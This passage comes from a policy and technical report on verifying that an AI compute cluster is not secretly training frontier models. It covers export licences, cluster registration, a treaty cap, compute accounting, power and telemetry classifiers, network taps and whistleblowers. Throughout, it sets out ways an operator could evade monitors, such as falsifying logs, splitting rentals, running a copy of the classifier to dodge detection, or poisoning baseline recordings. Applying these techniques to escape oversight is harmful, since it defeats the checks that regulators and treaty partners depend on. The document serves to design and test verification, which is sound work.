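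The usage logs are more promising, because a job that occupies every rack for four months should be conspicuous. But the operator writes the logs and could label the job as inference, and an operator that rents out whole machines may not know what its customers run. The conditions also required an outside assessor to visit every year, but only to certify security measures such as access controls. Companies had to report their own breaches, which mainly helps when the breach is accidental.

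Even if BIS auditors had arrived during the run, they might have struggled to prove a breach. A model was not covered until its training reached 10^26 operations, so until June the operator could have claimed that it would stop at 9×10^25. It could also have claimed that it would publish the weights, since BIS exempted intentional publication from all the conditions. Rahman sees a similar difficulty with secret sites, where a regulator who finds some chips may be unable to prove that they belong to a distributed training run.

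The finished model would be weak evidence of a breach, because estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are too imprecise to tell 8×10^25 FLOP from 1.2×10^26. The breach would probably come to light only if an employee or customer reported it.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 are meant to make violations easier to discover. As introduced, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give people who report export violations a share of the fines, which could help in a case like this one. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a means of verifying their location, which could help detect smuggling. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a case in which a smuggler reportedly installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. Location verification wouldn't reveal the forbidden run in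 India, because those chips would be where the operator had declared them.

### Twenty-two months on paper

BIS never enforced paragraph 7, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule (Miller & Chevalier, 2026).

The announcement left the rule's text in place. The Commerce Department told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that it had only started to rescind the rule and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The data-centre conditions were still in the Code in August 2026. According to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025), some companies heard that they could keep using the rule's exemptions from licensing. The law firm Pillsbury warned that companies might still be liable for ignoring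 the rule, since the government has five years to pursue export violations. BIS formally removed the rule on 19 November 2026.

A foreign government that had relied on paragraph 7 would have lost most of its reassurance through a press release, even though no operator had broken a promise. A verifier has to worry about the operator reversing any limit, physical or legal, and the regulator can also reverse a legal one.

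### Exports to China and the Gulf in late 2026

The conditions that replaced this approach mostly concern who uses the chips. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters can apply for licences to sell chips to China up to about the level of NVIDIA's H200. The chips must have less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth and score below 21,000 on the measure of arithmetic speed used in earlier export rules, now called total processing performance (TPP). The example cluster's GB200s each score about 40,000, so BIS would normally refuse a licence to send them to China.

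The exporter must certify that the buyer has no military purpose and that total shipments of the chip to China are no more than half of those to US customers. It must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Before export, an independent US laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' speed, memory and connections.

Buyers may train models on the chips, but a buyer that rents them out must promise not to pass weights trained on them to users not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, doubt that anyone can audit such promises well in China, where buyers can move chips after import and hide the real users behind shell companies. The laboratory test is easier to trust, but it takes place before the chips leave the United States, so it can't show how anyone uses them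 afterwards.

Exports to the Gulf also need licences. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes an exception for United Arab Emirates transactions that involve only preapproved entities. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each company could therefore build a cluster with more than three times as many chips as the example cluster.

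### Cloud contracts and customer checks

For several years, Chinese companies could apparently rent advanced AI chips that US export rules barred them from buying. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside those rules. Data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries grew to meet the demand.

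In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* introduced a licence requirement for supplying advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other listed countries. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s. That is about 300 GB200s, so the example cluster's operator could rent four racks to such companies before the rule applied. In 16-bit arithmetic, four racks working together would reach 10^24 FLOP in 45 days and 10^25 in about 15 months.

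BIS wants to hinder the training of advanced models, but the threshold also counts chips used for inference. The main use-based exemption covers commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. An operator that physically restricted its racks to inference would therefore still need a licence. BIS decides case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so the operator could offer the restriction as a reason to grant the licence.

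The rule relies on "know your customer" checks. The data centre has to find out who owns and controls its customers, and the chip supplier has to obtain records of those checks. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if the data centre refuses to provide the records, the supplier has to treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The rule also covers companies that train models on behalf of restricted ones, so customers can't easily avoid it by hiring someone else, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The obligations continue after delivery. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that data centres already serving restricted companies above the threshold had 90 days to obtain a licence, and that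 an operator that later takes on such customers needs one too.

A customer can try to stay below a threshold by splitting its rentals. Several experts Tang and Tran consulted pointed out that if a training run can be spread over ten clusters, the threshold may have to be ten times lower. Cloud companies would then have to compare payment details and access times across many accounts, most of them belonging to researchers and businesses that have done nothing wrong.

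Private contracts can forbid training directly. The provider checks compliance and can cut off a customer immediately instead of going to court. But its bills show GPU-hours, which both training and inference use. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the example cluster takes about 31 million GPU-hours. Ten customers who each bought a tenth of that could look like ten large users of inference.

In 2017 NVIDIA changed the licence for its consumer graphics driver to forbid use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. The cards still worked just as well in data centres, so the restriction depended on customers' honesty and on NVIDIA finding out about violations.

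A provider can make a ban on training more reliable by selling access to models instead of machines. Customers can then send prompts but can't run their own software. The provider could still train a model itself, because its contracts with customers don't prevent this.

### Registering clusters

A verifier can use a registration requirement to find large clusters, though the requirement doesn't forbid training. US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training, if its machines were in one data centre and connected by networking of over 100 Gb/s.

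The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which punishes wilfully withholding required information with a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Whether the example cluster would have been reportable depends on the precision at which its speed is measured, which the order didn't specify. By NVIDIA's ratings, which are about a tenth higher than Rahman's, the cluster can perform about 2.5×10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, both below the reporting threshold of 10^20. In 4-bit arithmetic it just passes the threshold, but developers can't yet train a whole frontier model with 4-bit numbers.

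The network condition also left a gap. If it applied to each link separately, an operator could have avoided reporting by giving every GPU a link of exactly 100 Gb/s. The 72 links of one rack would together have carried 900 GB/s, enough to send the gradient of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 in 1.5 seconds, so the unreported cluster could have trained such a model by the ordinary method.

Still, the idea of a network condition is useful for certification. Under the order, an operator that removed the fast network between racks would no longer have had to report, which gave operators an incentive to accept a physical limit. To limit training as well, the threshold would have to be thousands of times lower, since 100 Gb/s is 12,500 times the 1 MB/s cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest.

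Other governments are starting to ask for similar information. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

### A treaty cap

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make governments responsible for registering and monitoring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on their territory. Rahman calls this the most restrictive proposal in the literature. It differs enormously in scale from the American rules:

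| Rule | GB200s allowed before it applies | What they could perform in a year (16-bit, Rahman's rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, counting 4-bit operations | about 10,000 | 2.8×10^26 FLOP |
| BIS rule of November 2026, for restricted customers | about 300 | 8.5×10^24 FLOP |
| Draft treaty | 6 | 1.7×10^23 FLOP |

Only the treaty's limit keeps an unregistered cluster, working alone, well below 10^24 FLOP a year. But that limit also means that almost every useful AI cluster has to register, including any single rack of the example cluster. After registering, the operator would still have to show the verifier that the cluster wasn't training.

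Breaches would also be a matter between governments. A company that violates a BIS licence faces a US court, but no court can fine a major power for hiding a cluster. The draft instead lets the other parties respond with measures ranging from trade restrictions to sabotaging the hardware. Such measures may deter governments more than a fine would, but they also make a false accusation more dangerous, so the parties would need stronger evidence than company records.

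### Speed, cost and reach

Legal limits are quick to introduce. BIS's rule on remote access took effect within four days of its release. They also require little work at the start. BIS estimates that an export licence application takes about half an hour to fill in, not counting laboratory tests or customer checks. Counting the example cluster's chips by hand would take inspectors over 400 working hours. If a threshold turns out to be wrong, the regulator can change it without any change to the cluster's wiring.

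A rule can also cover reinforcement learning and fine-tuning inside a single rack, which a cap on traffic between racks doesn't affect. The 25% allowance in paragraph 7 was a poor attempt at this. A better rule would set a fixed limit in FLOP, as the draft treaty does for post-training, and specify whether generating answers counts toward it.

The main weakness of these limits is that an operator can break a rule without changing any hardware, and the evidence consists largely of records the operator keeps. Jurisdiction is also a problem, because BIS can regulate a data centre in Malaysia only through the chips' dependence on American technology, and this control weakens as Chinese chips improve. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing has made some approvals of foreign chips conditional on buying domestic ones as well. Even within its jurisdiction, BIS may not have the power it claims.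 WilmerHale notes that the agency had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now also maintains that renting out such access has been illegal since 2023, which conflicts with earlier advice that companies relied on.

Regulators could avoid part of the evidence problem by writing licence conditions about hardware instead of use. An inspector can test a condition such as "no connection leaving a rack may carry more than 1 MB/s" on any day, but checking a ban on training requires knowing everything the chips have done since the last visit. The licence would give inspectors a right of entry and make it an offence to break a seal. An operator that breached the licence could also lose its supply of new chips, which may matter more to a growing company than a fine.

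## Checking how the chips were used

A verifier can check compliance with a ban on training by auditing how chip time was used, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator declares every job, the verifier checks a sample of the declarations, and the two sides work out whether the remaining chip time would be enough for a forbidden run. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) worked out the original design.

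### How many hours need an explanation

The example cluster can perform about 2.8×10^26 FLOP a year in 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 3.5% of that, so the operator has to explain at least 96.5% of the cluster's chip time to rule one out.

| Run to rule out | GPU-hours it needs (16-bit) | Share of the year to explain, 16-bit | Share to explain, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 310,000 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
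| 10^25 FLOP | 3.1 million | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 31 million | 65% | 82% |

These shares apply to a single year. An operator who spreads a 10^25 run over 740 days needs only 1.7% of the chip time, so the verifier has to carry unexplained hours forward from one year to the next.

If customers leave the racks idle for 35% of the year, that is enough time for a 10^26 FLOP training run. The operator therefore also has to show that the chips really were idle, for example with a power meter, since a busy chip draws several times as much power as an idle one.

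The sample can be small. Suppose the operator's log divides the year into 1.2 million rack-hours and 3.5% of the entries are false. A random sample of 84 entries has a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. For a 10^26 run, with 35% of the entries false, seven entries would give the same chance.

A false entry is much harder to recognise. The operator could take about two minutes from every rack-hour instead of taking whole hours. Each entry would then be almost true, and the verifier would have to notice that the declared job should have finished two minutes earlier.

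### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit's design collects evidence on the chips themselves:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. It also calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the copy.
2. The operator keeps the copies and a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and some intermediate versions of the model.
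3. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The verifier repeats parts of the training to check it.

A false training history should be hard to invent, because each chip holds millions or billions of weights and a different training run is very unlikely to produce the same ones. Checking a cluster that only serves existing models would be simpler, since every snapshot of a chip's weights should match part of a permitted model.

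Shavit also calculates how many chips the inspectors have to examine in each inspection period:

s = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−f·M))) × M ÷ T

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of chips the run uses, f is the number of snapshots per chip per day, M is the number of days between inspections and T is the length of the run in days. Shavit's example uses a 90% chance, monthly inspections and one snapshot every ten days. Shavit also assumes a cheating operator gets the full rated speed out of every chip, so the run uses as few chips as possible.

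On the example cluster, a run of 10^25 FLOP over a year would then need 1.4% of the chips, and inspectors would need to examine about 14 chips a month. Snapshots taken before the run passes the threshold can't show that it did, so inspections at this rate catch an operator who continues for another 10^25 FLOP after the first 10^25.

The design still has gaps. The firmware has to find the weights in memory, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. The proposal therefore exempts some chips, and its guarantees cover only what the monitored chips did. An operator seeking a certificate would have to enrol every chip. Shavit reports no test of the system.

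### Reading the chips' own sensors

An operator who doesn't want to reveal code or data might prefer to share physical readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that uses nine readings reported by NVIDIA GPUs, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, in machines with up to eight GPUs. The classifier used half-minute windows of readings and was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training.

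They then tried to fool the classifier. Over five rounds they developed 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chip's clock or mixing training with inference, and retrained the classifier after each round. They also tested it on disguises left out of its training data, and it still caught at least 99.6% of multi-GPU training. The lowest detection rates, 43 to 87%, were for disguises designed by someone who could examine the classifier's inner workings. One of these ran a copy of the classifier alongside the training job and switched to other work whenever the copy's estimated probability of training reached 30%.

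Even the ordinary error rate is a problem for compute accounting. At the 10^25 threshold, a verifier can leave only 3.5% of chip time unexplained, and false flags on an honest cluster would use up most of that. With 10,008 GPUs, the classifier would wrongly flag about 880,000 half-minute windows a day. The verifier could ignore flags that don't persist, but the errors probably cluster in particular kinds of work, so some false flags would persist for hours. At the 10^26 threshold, where 35% may remain unexplained, the error rate matters much less.

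Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the operator can't falsify the readings, which would require hardware protection that doesn't exist yet.

### Measuring the power from outside

A verifier can avoid this problem by measuring the current in the power cable. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. The most recognisable part of training was the optimiser's weight update. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip briefly draws less power.

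Gargiulo and Kulp tested the classifier on four disguises, each time leaving the one being tested out of the training data. It detected three of them at least 99% of the time. The hardest to detect mixed occasional LoRA updates into a lot of inference, and the detection rate fell to between 48 and 88%, depending on the model. A separate rule based on the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69%, so an operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours to do the same training.

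A verifier can also look for anything that differs from the permitted work, without knowing what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current supplied to an H200 while it read prompts, generated answers and stood idle, then flagged any current that didn't match. The method detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, probes on every GPU in the example cluster would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The real figure could be quite different, because less than half an hour of the test period was declared inference and the rest was idle time.

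The recordings of permitted work are the weak point, because the operator controls the chip while the verifier makes them. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 five-second windows. Adding 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to these made the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and regularly run known training jobs to test the monitor. The operator would also have to declare every type of work in advance, which would be a heavy burden for a company that serves many models. The experiment covered only one small model.

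A meter on the whole building would be cheaper than 10,008 probes. During ordinary training, all the chips calculate and then pause to exchange data about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for tracking this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step. This hid the training in up to 73% of windows, but the method still caught 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. In a small training experiment, the same disguise needed 93% more compute to produce an equally good model.

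The hidden run in these simulations took up 90% of the facility's computing load. The operator of the example cluster could instead use five of the 139 racks for a year and still reach 10^25 FLOP. That would be less than 4% of the load, and the simulations don't show whether the method could find it. If the racks used DiLoCo, they would also pause at different times, which should make the rhythm even harder to detect. The verifier would probably need a meter on each rack.

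### How much work a power meter can miss

Power readings could also put a limit on how much computation a cluster has done, since every calculation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation would still be possible within that limit. The main difficulty is that the energy used per operation varies. On an NVIDIA A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. An operator could therefore use numbers that need less energy, such as zeros, in the declared work and use the energy saved for hidden work.

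They express the largest amount of hidden work, β, as a share of the chip's rated capacity. It is the smaller of two values:

- **Energy available:** h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b
- **Time available:** (1 − h) × γ

The variable h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The energy per declared operation lies between r_low and r_high, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation, 0.51 picojoules. The term b, about 0.26, allows for uncertainty about how much power the chip draws for things other than calculations. The factor γ is 2 if the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers and the declared work uses 16-bit ones, because the chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast.

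The operator can hide the most when h is 42%. Both values are then 1.16, so the meter can't rule out that the operator hid more operations than the chip could perform doing only 16-bit work. This is an upper bound that a real operator might not reach. In a test on an A100, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

The bound falls as the verifier learns more. At its rated 16-bit speed, the example cluster could perform 7.1×10^26 FLOP a year. If its chips behaved like A100s, the possible hidden work would be:

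| What the verifier knows or assumes, each row adding to the last | Hidden share of rated capacity | Example cluster, FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 8.2×10^26 |
| Energy used when the verifier repeats the declared work | 0.34 | 2.4×10^26 |
| Hidden work resembles one of two tested transformer workloads | 0.071 | 5.0×10^25 |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 | 4.2×10^25 |

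None of these cases would rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, and only the last two would rule out 10^26. Every case below the first row also requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which no available method can establish if the operator wants to hide it. Power readings can support compute accounting but can't replace it, because too much computation could go undetected.

### Recording the traffic and repeating the work

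Network taps give the verifier evidence about what the chips were computing. In Cankaya's protocol, a tap records the time and a hash of each message, while the operator keeps the message. The verifier later asks for some of the messages, and each must match its hash. A computer that both sides trust repeats the calculation to check whether the declared model produces the recorded answer.

Taps on the connections to the outside world show prompts and answers. Taps on the storage network show which weights the operator loads and saves, and taps between racks would capture gradients. Cankaya argues that perfect taps at the edge of the site would be enough in principle, because all instructions and results must cross it. In practice, an operator could hide data in packet timing or unused parts of packet headers, so taps inside the building may also be needed.

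Copper cables are harder to tap than optical fibre. A simple splitter can copy the light in a fibre, but a copper tap has to read and rebuild the signal. Cankaya expects copper taps to take at least a year to reach manufacturing, and their makers would need help from the companies that supply switches or signal chips. Stock exchanges already use programmable chips that can process and timestamp traffic at 800 Gb/s, five times the speed of Amodo's fingerprinting prototype. But in April 2026 Cankaya was still calling for a first demonstration on an inference cluster, so there are no test results yet against an operator who cheats.

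When a verifier repeats the work, the new answer may not match the recorded one even if the operator is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. When a GPU processes several requests together, that order can depend on which requests share the batch. A tiny difference can change one word of a model's answer, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

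A verifier can feed the recorded answer back into the model one token at a time and check whether the model could plausibly have chosen each token. In *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025), the operator and the verifier also use the same random seed, which leaves the operator little freedom to pick other tokens. After 300 tokens, this method could distinguish the full model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly.

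This shows that the declared model produced the answers, but an operator could answer every request honestly and train in the time left over. The verifier therefore has to measure how long the declared work takes on the same type of rack and count any extra time as unexplained. Re-running training is less exact, because small differences build up from step to step. The verifier can limit this buildup by re-running short stretches of training between saved versions of the model.

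Repeating 84 rack-hours a year would take very little computing time. The greater drawback is disclosure, since the operator would have to give the trusted computer its weights and code, as well as some customers' prompts. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

### Six layers of evidence

Since each method has gaps, a verifier would want to combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, three based on equipment and three on people.

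| Layer | What the verifier can learn | What the operator has to give up | Tests against an uncooperative operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | What kind of work the chips report | Signed logs, hashes or sensor readings | Disguised training, with untampered readings assumed |
| Network taps | What enters and leaves the machines | Hashes, and the content of some messages | No demonstration yet |
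| Physical sensors | Whether power use fits the declared work | Access to cables, and recordings of permitted work | On single GPUs; only simulated for whole buildings |
| Whistleblower programmes | False logs, hidden sites, intentions | Control over what staff may report | Long experience in other fields |
| Interviews | Whether staff accounts fit the records | Access to staff | Used in weapons inspections |
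| Intelligence gathering | Undeclared sites and purchases | Nothing | Long experience in arms control |

If each layer missed a cheating operator half the time and the misses were unrelated, all six would fail together only 1.6% of the time. But the misses are partly related, because the three equipment layers all compare evidence with the operator's declarations, so one well-prepared lie could weaken all three.

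Intelligence agencies would have trouble monitoring a declared cluster from a distance. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that gradient traffic stays on the internal network. They also find that a site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, which doesn't distinguish it from other large electricity consumers. Agencies would learn more from people who know what the cluster is doing.

Whistleblowers can report things that no instrument records, such as a manager telling engineers to relabel a training job. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs and details of the country's secret weapons programme. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Staff of a government project would run similar risks, and a foreign verifier could do little to protect them. Company employees are easier to protect. California's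 SB 53 covers certain employees who report catastrophic risks, though a breach of the training certificate might not count as one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties in large cases, and a treaty could offer similar rewards.

The value of interviews depends on whether staff can speak freely. Before the 2003 war, many Iraqi scientists refused to talk to UN weapons inspectors without an official present or a tape recorder running.

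A credible witness can disprove a certificate, but the verifier can't account for any chip-hours just because no employee has reported a violation. People are therefore most useful for telling the verifier which logs and racks to check.

Auditors can check financial records to see whether the declared work had paying customers. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the example cluster could earn about $263 million a year. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would leave a $93 million gap in that revenue, which auditors should notice. A run of 10^25 FLOP would leave a gap of only $9 million, which the operator could blame on discounts or a slow month. The operator could also fill the gap by having a friendly company pay for inference that never took place.

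Records from suppliers and customers are harder to falsify than the operator's own books, but auditors can still miss large frauds. Auditors approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before it collapsed in 2020, when €1.9 billion of its reported cash turned out not to exist. In certification, invoices are probably most useful for finding undeclared hardware, because a single additional rack costs millions of dollars and the seller and shipping company also have records of the purchase.
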